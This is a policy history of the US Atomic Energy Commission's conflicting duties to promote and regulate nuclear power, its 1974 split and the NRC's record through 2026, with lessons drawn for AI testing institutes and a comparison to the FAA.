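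The NRC sponsored two detailed histories of this period. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) covers the years to 1962, and *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) covers 1963 to 1971. Walker writes that he had complete access to the records and that the NRC put no restrictions on him. He is often generous to the AEC, which makes his criticisms more convincing, since the NRC might benefit a little from an unflattering picture of its predecessor.

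### Two duties in one law

Congress created the AEC through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The act also named peaceful aims, including "strengthening free competition in private enterprise". But it gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel and technology, so the AEC had no private industry to promote.

By the early 1950s, the AEC and its supporters in Congress wanted to develop civilian nuclear power because they worried about future fossil fuel shortages and about the Soviet Union getting ahead in the field. Time magazine reported that the AEC's five commissioners took turns reading from a 105-page statement asking Congress to give private companies a larger role.

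In the Atomic Energy Act of August 1954, Congress told the AEC "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy", as far as public health and safety allowed. It also let the AEC make rules "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property". But Congress did not say how safe a reactor had to be. It left that judgment to the AEC, which was also responsible for getting reactors built.

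The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing, in the words of the NRC's *History*, "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Some commissioners worried more about inhibiting growth than about protecting the public. One of them, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The AEC promoted nuclear power by offering to do research for power companies in its national laboratories, to subsidise the companies' own research, and to waive for seven years its usual charge for lending them nuclear fuel. By early 1961, three power reactors were running and twelve more were planned or under construction. The AEC's contractors, who ran its laboratories and weapons plants, employed about 125,000 people in 1969, compared with about 7,200 on its own staff. The laboratories also did much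 of the research on reactor safety, so the regulators depended on them for evidence.

The AEC also worked on nuclear weapons. Its own reactors did not need licences, and the head of regulation could only advise on their safety. When the AEC defended its record on radiation, it was sometimes protecting its bomb tests and weapons plants rather than the power industry.

### A congressional committee that wanted more reactors

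The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, was the AEC's only oversight committee. Both houses sent it every bill on atomic energy and usually accepted its advice. By the early 1960s the AEC also needed the committee's authorisation for its entire budget. Unlike most agencies, the AEC could not turn to another committee when this one opposed it.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy often thought the AEC promoted nuclear power too slowly. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed requiring the AEC itself to build six power reactors of different designs, and the House narrowly defeated the bill. Holifield chaired the committee in alternate Congresses during the 1960s. He complained about safety procedures that he thought held up the industry, and accused the industry's critics of "scare tactics".

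Commissioners could also have close personal ties to Congress. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*, a critical account in the trade press, says that Gordon Dean's only relevant qualification for joining the AEC in 1949 was having been a law partner of Senator Brien McMahon, for whom the 1946 Act was named. Dean became chairman the following year.

Even a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had to please the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which makes it harder to blame the AEC's dual mandate for every lenient decision. The committee also sometimes strengthened scrutiny, through the 1957 reforms that followed the Fermi dispute and in 1962, when it pressed the AEC to put technical experts on its licensing boards.

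### The internal separation of 1961

At first, the head of regulation, Harold Price, reported to the AEC's general manager, who also ran its development programmes. In 1961 the commissioners had Price and his staff report directly to them instead. Two years later the regulators moved to a building 18 miles from headquarters. The immediate reason was a lack of office space, but the move also made their separation from the development programmes more visible.

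The AEC added other barriers. From 1962, a three-member licensing board, usually with a majority of outside experts, held a public hearing on each proposed reactor. Staff who had worked on a contested application could not discuss it privately with the board or the commissioners. In 1969, the commissioners created a separate panel to hear some of the appeals they would otherwise have decided themselves.

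The same five commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and regulation. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that they spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Price had 540 of the AEC's roughly 7,000 staff in 1971. According to Walker, other AEC offices understood that reactor safety was vital, but saw an advantage in keeping the regulators isolated, few in number and overworked.

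The promotional staff could also influence the rules directly. In 1966 Price's staff drafted guidance against building any reactor in an active earthquake zone. Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, feared that it would rule out too many sites and impose unreasonable costs. After long discussions with his division, the regulators produced a version in 1969 that no longer specifically banned building over an active fault, although its other provisions made approval of such a site very unlikely. Industry representatives still complained that it was too expensive to follow.

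Internal separation did allow some refusals. The regulatory staff opposed a reactor at Bodega Head in California because of the earthquake risk, and the company gave up the site. The staff accepted a site at Malibu, but the licensing board required better protection against ground movement, and the commissioners upheld its ruling. Walker concludes that these decisions were "not foregone conclusions", at least when some of the staff had serious doubts. He also notes that reactor orders were booming by the time the commissioners ruled on Malibu, so they had little reason to fear that a refusal would damage the industry.

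People inside the AEC had considered full separation for years. Seaborg and Price remarked in 1970 that the AEC had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years". In 1968 its general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, told the commissioners that a separate agency would offer "maximum objectivity and impartiality" in judging safety. He still advised against it because it would burden the AEC's development programmes, duplicate administrative work and make informal consultation harder. Some of these drawbacks were real, since few people understood reactors, but the burden on development was partly a burden on the AEC's promotional work.

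### An accident study that the AEC did not publish

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study by its Brookhaven laboratory of how bad a reactor accident could be. The worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Congress used the study when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor accident, on top of $60 million from private insurers. Power companies would not build reactors without the government insurance, which was due to end for new reactors in 1967.

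At a hearing in 1964, Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the study before seeking an extension. Brookhaven began work that summer. Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, led the AEC committee that supervised it.

The planned reactors were now much larger, so they would contain more radioactive material. The Brookhaven scientists assumed that a reactor's safety systems had failed and that the building around it had a large hole. They found that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion in damage. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths, but the scientists soon decided to leave out casualties because they thought the figures were too uncertain and would cause an emotional reaction.

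Beck hoped to balance these figures with evidence that such an accident was very unlikely. He asked a consulting firm to estimate the probability from 1,500 reactor-years of American experience. The firm was 95% confident that the probability was no higher than one in 500 per reactor each year. A simple calculation for a record without a catastrophe gives the same limit. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.002, or one in 500. The firm thought the true risk was much smaller, and expert guesses went as low as one in a billion, a factor of two million below the firm's limit.

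The AEC needed a frightening worst case to justify the insurance, but opponents could use the same figures against new reactors. An official in the reactor development division warned that opponents would ignore any statement about how unlikely the accident was. Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, whose chairman suggested sending Congress a brief statement instead.

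Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish. He told his colleagues that they were considering reactors near cities while saying that the risk was "not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume". The other commissioners preferred a short letter. In June 1965 Seaborg told the Joint Committee, without giving figures, that damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study. Holifield had approved a draft of the letter.

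The AEC then kept Brookhaven's work secret. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded a trade journal not to report it. When a critic of nuclear power asked for a copy, Palfrey, who had wanted to publish the work, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The AEC kept the drafts and meeting minutes in its files until 1973, when it released them under threat of a lawsuit.

The AEC withheld the damage estimates mainly to protect the industry's growth, a reason officials gave in their own meetings and memos. Walker similarly concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". Nobody knew enough to give a reliable probability of an accident, but the AEC could have published that uncertainty along with the estimates, as it had in 1957. Ordinary secrecy doesn't explain the decision well, because Beck had shown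 the drafts to industry. Holifield's approval made the decision easier, but the AEC had already chosen to withhold the figures.

Beck's role shows the limits of internal separation. He was one of the AEC's most senior regulators, and the withheld report was his own project. He at first favoured publishing at least the general results, but the commissioners he worked for were also responsible for promoting reactors, and he went along with withholding it.

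### The dispute with Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the Livermore laboratory, which the University of California ran for the AEC. The AEC had asked Gofman to set up a programme there on the biological effects of radiation. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin examined the claim and thought the number was closer to 4,000. AEC officials welcomed his criticism of Sternglass but urged him to publish his own estimate separately from it, in a technical journal, and he refused.

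That autumn, Gofman and Tamplin turned to the limits on radiation from civilian nuclear activities. The average dose allowed for the population was 170 millirems a year, somewhat more than many people receive from natural sources. They calculated that this dose would cause about 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if every American received it, an estimate they later raised to 32,000. They wanted the AEC to cut the limit to a tenth.

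The AEC replied that power stations released only a small fraction of the radiation the rules allowed, so the public would never receive such a dose. It had also based its limits on the advice of outside scientific bodies. Gofman and Tamplin answered that if industry did not need the higher limit, the AEC had no reason to keep it.

In June 1971 the AEC proposed that designers keep the dose to anyone living beside a reactor to about 5 millirems a year, a hundredth of the existing limit for an individual. Gofman and Tamplin were partly responsible for this change, but the AEC had other critics. Minnesota, for example, had tried in 1969 to impose much stricter limits on a reactor at Monticello. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that a population dose of 170 millirems a year would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually, most likely 6,000. This was well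 below the two scientists' estimate, but the committee agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high.

Tamplin lost most of his research staff, and Gofman left Livermore in 1973 after losing AEC funding. Both believed the AEC was punishing them. Walker found that Seaborg had resisted pressure to punish them because he expected their claims to fail once people knew the facts. Other officials or the laboratory's managers could still have retaliated.

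The AEC's mandate to promote nuclear power explains this dispute less well than it explains the hidden accident study. Scientists disagreed about the effects of small doses, and the AEC's limits were in line with expert advice when it set them. The attempt to separate Tamplin's estimate from his criticism of Sternglass looks more like deliberate protection of the agency, but the estimate concerned fallout from weapons, so an agency that tested bombs and had nothing to do with power stations might have done the same. The mandate better explains why the AEC defended a higher limit than the industry needed, though officials might also have feared that lowering it would seem to admit that the old one was dangerous.

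### The Calvert Cliffs judgment

In January 1970 a new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. The effects of a nuclear power station included the warm water it discharged into a river or bay, which could harm fish. The AEC had previously said it had no authority over such effects because its job was to control radiation.

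The AEC did not finish its rules for applying the National Environmental Policy Act until December 1970. Its licensing boards would consider environmental effects other than radiation only if someone raised them at the hearing, and no one could raise them at hearings announced before March 1971, 14 months after the law took effect. If another agency certified that a reactor met water quality standards, the AEC would not investigate further. It did not plan to reconsider reactors already under construction until their owners applied for an operating licence, when changes would be much more expensive.

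Opponents of a reactor at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed with them on all the main points. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". He said that fear of a national power crisis must not create a "blackout of environmental consideration".

James Schlesinger, who became chairman in August, decided not to appeal. The AEC had to write new rules and reconsider dozens of reactors, which delayed licensing for well over a year. That October, he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. The law had not changed, and the AEC still had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, so a different chairman could evidently make some difference.

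The AEC had published the rules that the court rejected, so ordinary secrecy played no part in this case. Neither did a lack of scientific knowledge. Congress had given the AEC mixed instructions. It had passed the environmental law, but the Joint Committee was pressing the AEC to license reactors faster, and the committee's chairman, John Pastore, complained to Seaborg about "undue delays". The AEC also had a legal tradition of regulating only radiation hazards. Still, its rules consistently favoured avoiding delay over protecting the environment, as one would expect of an agency that counted a late reactor as a failure. Its mandate to promote nuclear power and the pressure from the Joint Committee both explain this, and their effects are hard to separate because both pushed the AEC in the same direction.

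### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the nuclear reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to spray or flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC had once expected the strong building around a reactor to contain the radioactive material even if this system failed. By 1966, its experts had realised that the molten core of one of the new, larger reactors might break through the building, so public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full size.

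A task force that reported on the problem in 1967 expressed confidence in the existing systems but asked for more research. The AEC published the report, but its press release did not mention the findings. The agency also removed the report number, which made copies harder to obtain.

Shaw's division controlled the research, but its priority was developing breeder reactors, the type planned at the Fermi site. Seaborg called this work "a priority national goal". When budgets tightened, Shaw cut research on the safety of ordinary reactors and increased spending on breeder safety to $7 million in the 1970 fiscal year. The safeguards committee complained repeatedly that important tests were late or had stopped.

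In November and December 1970, engineers at the AEC's Idaho test site heated a small model core, let its cooling water escape through a break and turned on the emergency supply. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so water had fewer ways to reach the fuel. But the engineers had not expected this result, so it cast doubt on the calculations that companies used to show that their emergency cooling systems would work.

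Manufacturers said the metal tubes around the fuel would survive as long as temperatures stayed below 2,700°F. But when scientists at the Oak Ridge laboratory tested the tubes, they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. If the tubes shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water could not cool.

In March 1971 Price told the safeguards committee that his staff were no longer sure they could vouch for the cooling systems of several reactors awaiting licences. He set up a group under Stephen Hanauer, his technical adviser, and tried to avoid public discussion until the group reported. Hanauer learned that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs, and that the test model was in pieces and there was no money to rebuild it.

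The AEC also kept the results from the Joint Committee until two committee members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The Washington Post reported the failed tests on 26 May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim standards, which allowed the tubes to reach 2,300°F.

Groups opposing individual reactors challenged these standards, so the AEC held a single national hearing, which sat for about six months in total between January 1972 and July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the AEC was relying on computer models it had not properly tested. Its representatives cross-examined government witnesses and obtained internal documents. Several experts from the AEC's own laboratories said they had doubts about the standards. One of them, William Cottrell of Oak Ridge, was hardly an opponent of nuclear power. In the 1960s he had complained that Brookhaven's accident study was too gloomy.

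In December 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and tightened the rules for calculating how a cooling system would perform. It still maintained that the systems would work. Its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already taken safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw had resigned.

Knowledge was scarce, and both sides could reasonably interpret the Idaho tests differently. But the AEC had helped create the shortage by giving priority to the breeder reactor. Effort had moved towards a visible new technology and away from tests whose best possible result was that nothing went wrong, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

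The promotion mandate was one of several causes. The Joint Committee also wanted the breeder reactor, and White House budget officials asked why the AEC needed safety research if it was already licensing reactors. The AEC could not easily call the research urgent without casting doubt on its own licences. A separate regulator might have faced the same question, but it would have had no breeder programme competing with safety research for money.

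The AEC kept quiet about the test results in early 1971 for more than one reason. Price's staff needed time to understand them, which might justify delaying publication by a few weeks. They also worried that opponents would use the tests to hold up licences. The AEC even concealed the results from the congressional committee that was pressing it to speed up licensing, so pressure from Congress could have contributed to the silence without anyone there asking for secrecy.

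### Why Congress broke up the AEC

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) explains that the act split the AEC into the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which both began work on 19 January 1975. ERDA took over the weapons programme, the national laboratories and the development of reactors. It also received research on coal, solar power and other energy sources from several other agencies. The NRC took over licensing and regulation, and had its own research office.

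The AEC's two successors still tend to emphasise different parts of this history. The NRC (2014) describes the split as "separating the regulator from the promoter" and credits it with making nuclear oversight credible. The Department of Energy (2025), which absorbed ERDA in 1977, gives more attention to energy research and the laboratories' role in its announcement of Wellock and Boyle's book.

The Senate bill was meant to bring together the government's scattered energy research and to "upgrade" the regulation of nuclear power. Distrust of the AEC had grown with each of the disputes over radiation, the environment and emergency cooling. Critics had argued in general terms that an agency should not regulate what it promotes, and they could now also point to test results and a court judgment.

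President Nixon proposed the reorganisation before the oil crisis, which is often given as the other reason for it. He called for both an energy research agency and a separate nuclear regulator on 29 June 1973, more than three months before Arab oil producers began their embargo in October. The government was already worried about energy supplies, and the embargo made Congress treat the plan as urgent.

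The wish for a single energy research agency could have led to the split even if everyone had trusted the AEC. An agency that studied coal and solar power as well as reactors would have been a strange place to license nuclear power stations, so the regulators had to move elsewhere. But research policy alone did not require an independent commission, and it does little to explain why the regulators got their own research office. That office makes more sense as a response to the emergency cooling dispute, when the regulators had depended on a promotional division for their tests. The energy shortage therefore seems to explain the timing of the split better than distrust of the AEC does, but distrust seems to explain why the new regulator was independent.

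Supporters of nuclear power could also want the split for the industry's sake. Holifield, who had spent nearly three decades trying to get more reactors built, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives. By 1974 opponents could cite the AEC's two duties against every licence it issued. A regulator that did not also promote reactors might reassure the public, and perhaps help the industry more than the AEC's promotion could.

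## What splitting the Atomic Energy Commission achieved

After January 1975, American nuclear regulators no longer worked for an agency that was also trying to get reactors built. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* declared it in the public interest to separate licensing from the AEC's other work. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that Congress had wanted to "prevent safety from being compromised by promotional concerns". It is hard to say how well the split worked, because critics have accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both of being too lenient with the nuclear industry and of stifling it.

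### What moved in 1975

About 6,320 AEC employees went to ERDA, the new energy research agency, which took over the promotional and weapons work. About 1,970 regulatory staff went to the NRC. The AEC had 540 regulators in 1971, so its regulatory staff more than tripled before the split, if both figures count the same kinds of job.

The NRC therefore began with the AEC's people and kept many of its procedures. Five commissioners still ran the agency, licensing boards held hearings, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed applications. A company still needed a construction permit and, several years later, an operating licence. The main change inside the agency was the new research office.

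### What Three Mile Island revealed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators did not recognise the leak for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The accident had very minor effects on public health, but it led to a close examination of the four-year-old NRC.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an overview of their findings, Kemeny and his colleagues wrote that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced regulation, and that they had seen it in key officials below the top level. They thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience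 ahead of safety.

Several of their examples support this:

- In 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the trade association that had advised the AEC on its unpublished accident study, objected, and the NRC delayed. The lack of a full display of core temperatures then added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.
- The NRC sometimes reduced fines to spare companies financial hardship.
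- It had not made operating plants adopt stricter emergency plans. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Congress that it had to balance cost against safety, but the congressional committee found that the cost would not be significant.

Other failures look more like bad management. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the emergency cooling during an incident. The NRC's published account listed the incident under "valve malfunction" and did not mention the operators' actions. A worried inspector spent five months trying to interest his superiors, then went directly to two commissioners. They took him seriously, but they met him only a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

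His superiors might have ignored him because they wanted to promote nuclear power, but Kemeny's commission had a simpler explanation for much of this. NRC staff concentrated on equipment and paid too little attention to the people operating it. The agency also had no systematic way to learn from incidents. Its offices rarely shared information, and strict rules against private discussions of licensing cases kept the commissioners from talking to some of their own key staff. The AEC had used similar rules to keep its judgments impartial, so one of its methods of internal separation had made the new agency less informed.

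The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. He reported in January 1980 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not hardware. Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Kemeny's commission wanted someone from outside the NRC who could bring in new staff and change attitudes. But the NRC kept its five-member structure and survived what Wellock and Boyle describe as efforts to dismantle it.

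The Kemeny findings are good evidence that separation did not quickly change how regulators thought. They do not show that separation was useless, because nobody knows how the AEC would have behaved if it had survived until 1979. Four years was also a short time for an agency that had inherited its staff from the AEC to change. Some of the faults, such as licensing plants with safety questions still open, required new procedures more than a change in regulators' loyalties.

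### The complaint that the NRC became too cautious

By 2025 the NRC's most powerful critic was President Trump, who thought it had become too cautious. He complained in Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), that the agency tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. He objected to its assumption that any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. He also said that charging applicants by the hour gave the NRC a reason to work slowly.

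Trump pointed out that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and that only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. But the NRC took over in January 1975, so the period he treats as successful includes almost four years under the separate regulator. The figures therefore fit poorly with the idea that separation itself stopped construction.

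Licensing has been slow. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that favours Trump's changes, reports that in 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors. The agency grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010, yet it took nearly four years to license the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Most of the other projects were never completed.

Slow licensing probably discouraged some companies, but it cannot explain all of this. Several companies obtained licences and never built anything, partly because natural gas had become cheap. The first new reactor at Vogtle entered commercial operation in 2023, more than a decade after the NRC licensed it, and its supplier went bankrupt in the meantime.

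A delay also costs much more once construction is under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company borrows at 8% a year. A two-year delay adds about $33 million in interest if the company has spent $200 million on planning, but about $1.3 billion if it has spent $8 billion on construction. Interest rates, unfinished designs and inexperienced builders can therefore raise costs more than a slow first review does. The NRC can also cause expensive delays if it demands changes late. Under the old two-stage system, the full safety review came after companies had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and Kemeny's commission worried that this would make the NRC reluctant to order major changes.

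The NRC has recently become faster, which is the best recent evidence that it had been slower than necessary. In September 2026 it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months. Freedom Bunker says the original estimate was 36 months. A small reactor is not directly comparable with Vogtle, and nobody yet knows whether the faster review missed anything. But the NRC sped up without regaining the AEC's laboratories or reactor programmes, so a government that wants quicker decisions does not need to undo the split.

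### The ADVANCE Act and the NRC's mission

Congress had responded to the complaint before Trump returned to office. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

The NRC's lawyers had to determine whether this was a new mandate to promote. Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, concluded that it was not. Congress had told the NRC to remain consistent with the 1974 law that created it as a non-promotional regulator. An early draft of the bill would have added improving "the general welfare" to the agency's statutory mission, but Congress dropped those words.

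Supporters of nuclear power wanted more. The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation, had suggested in 2023 that the NRC should consider the harm to health and the climate if its refusal of a reactor led to a fossil-fuel plant on the site instead. This repeats the over-caution argument. Ezell and colleagues replied that Congress had not given the NRC authority to weigh such costs and benefits.

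In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Christopher Hanson (2025), then the NRC's chair, agreed with the lawyers. He argued that an instruction not to limit something unnecessarily describes what an agency should avoid, and implies that some limits are necessary. He proposed a mission statement that stayed close to the words of the Act, but his colleagues preferred one that was more positive about nuclear technology. In the version that the NRC (2025) announced that January, the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology "for the benefit of society and the environment". Hanson thought the last phrase was redundant, because the NRC must issue a licence once an applicant has met its requirements, whatever the benefits.

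Trump went further in May 2025. Ten months earlier, in the ADVANCE Act, Congress had told the NRC not to get in the way of nuclear power without good reason. Trump cited that act as his authority and ordered that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He also told the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, decide on new reactors within 18 months and rewrite its regulations in the same period. His order could not change the 1974 law, but it restored much of the dual mandate that Congress had tried to end.

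### What the NRC has done since

The NRC has moved quickly. According to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), it finished a new licensing framework for many types of reactor about 21 months before its deadline. It also granted TerraPower the first construction permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor, to be built in Wyoming. It normally completes three to six sets of rules a year, but by May 2026 it was working on 33. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "We are not rushing our work", and explained that staff had been developing much of the technical basis for more than a decade. He admitted that some rules would miss the 18-month target.

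The agency has lost experienced people at the same time. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported by Freedom Bunker. Most people the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the loss of senior experts was "an unsustainable dynamic" (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). The GAO (2026) also reported that the NRC had carried out none of the GAO's nine priority recommendations from a year earlier. It listed the licensing of advanced reactors, which needs enough knowledgeable staff, among the matters requiring prompt attention.

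Some of the new rules affect safeguards created in response to the AEC's failures. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse test results from reactors that the Energy or Defense Departments had already authorised. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the regulator will again rely more on evidence from an organisation that wants reactors to succeed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC insists it will still review every application independently, and that it amended the rule to state that safety standards would not change. Reusing good data is sensible, but reviewers who do not repeat a test need enough time and expertise to find its flaws.

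A rule published in November reduces the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC had tried to keep the committee's warning about the Fermi reactor confidential. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that under the rule the committee would no longer regularly review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule, and the NRC can still ask the committee for specific reviews.

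Another November rule will impose strict deadlines on public hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the parties need not disclose nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications. Withholding these was already common practice, but internal documents helped critics challenge the AEC's emergency cooling standards in the 1970s. The NRC did listen to some objections, and dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers.

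Inspections may also become less frequent. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40% while keeping the inspectors based permanently at the plants. Kemeny's commission had criticised the NRC for relying too much on companies' own records. Shortly before the Three Mile Island accident, the principal inspector for the reactor that was damaged had completed an inspection without physically examining any equipment.

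The most serious concern is whether the NRC can still refuse the administration anything. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that Trump fired Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson had spoken out about the importance of independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. That summer Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told Energy Department officials to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, says the agency "is no longer an independent regulator".

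Nieh rejects this. He told senators that there would be "no rubber-stamping", and *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports his view that rapidly growing demand for power requires regulators to act faster. The industry also has reasons to want a credible regulator. In The Bulwark's *DOGE Targeting Nuclear Safety Brings Back Memories of Three Mile Island*, Todd Abrajano, who runs a nuclear trade association, said that many of the changes came from the ADVANCE Act and that the country needed both efficient reviews and rigorous standards.

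Cohen's remark reflects one official's expectation and does not establish what NRC staff did. The new reactors have not run yet, so they have no safety record to judge. But Hanson's firing is strong evidence that structural separation did not protect the regulator from a president who wanted more reactors.

### How far the comparison carries to AI testers

The AEC licensed reactors, owned laboratories and paid for reactor designs. The two AI institutes do none of these things, so some of the nuclear history applies poorly to them. Neither institute has a large development programme competing with safety research for money. The complaint about over-caution applies least, because neither can refuse or delay permission.

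The pressure from above is much more similar. Trump wants the NRC to help produce American dominance in the nuclear market, much as the American centre has to help secure it in AI standards. British ministers also want their AI industry to grow. Several lessons from the NRC depend on this pressure, or on how testers get their evidence, and do not require a power to license:

- **Moving an office does not change its staff's outlook.** If Congress moved the American centre to another department, the same people would probably go with it. The problem should be smaller than in 1975, because the centre is only about three years old and has had less time to develop settled habits.
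- **Separation from promotion does not prevent political control.** Trump could fire an NRC commissioner despite the agency's legal independence. The American centre has much less protection. A new law would have to deal with dismissal as well as location.
- **A promotion mandate can come back without a merger.** The NRC acquired one largely through a presidential order. Ministers can change the AI institutes' published remits even more easily.
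- **Testers need evidence of their own.** An AI tester who only reads a developer's safety report is in much the same position as an inspector who only reads a power company's records. UK AISI's own attacks on models are a better check.
- **Barriers between staff can hide warnings.** Rules that keep testers away from promotional staff should not also stop them from telling senior officials about a danger. At the NRC, a warning about the mistake that operators later repeated at Three Mile Island took months to reach anyone who would act on it.

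The over-caution lesson would matter more if either government gave its institute power to delay releases.

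## What other agencies with two mandates show

The AEC is only one case, and nuclear weapons make it unusual. Four other bodies regulated an industry while they, or the ministry they belonged to, promoted it. Each failed badly enough that its government reorganised it or rewrote its duties. Critics blamed the combination of duties each time, but the official inquiries only partly agreed. A statistical comparison of American agencies links combined duties to worse performance, though its author doubts that combined duties explain the regulatory failures before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

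### The Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote and regulate aviation from the start. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains that a 1958 law required the agency to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted its development and safety, and to promote, encourage and develop civil aeronautics.

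In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to re-examine the agency's dual mandate. The NTSB later blamed a contractor that had packed oxygen generators badly, the airline that should have supervised the contractor, and the FAA. The NTSB had wanted smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold for years, but the FAA had decided they would cost too much. The FAA's duty to promote aviation may have influenced that decision, but a regulator with no such duty also has to consider costs.

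The FAA kept its duty to encourage aviation when Congress changed the law in October 1996, though many people remember that change as the end of the agency's dual mandate. In their report on the bill, congressional negotiators said that safety and security were the FAA's highest priority, but that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress struck the word "promoting" from one passage and left "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". Under the U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, as it stood in December 2025, the head of the FAA still "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

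The best-known later failure concerned Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. For years, the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking that its aircraft met the rules. Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly inadequate, that these employees had conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. They also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. Congress then gave the FAA more control over the company employees who check aircraft on its behalf.

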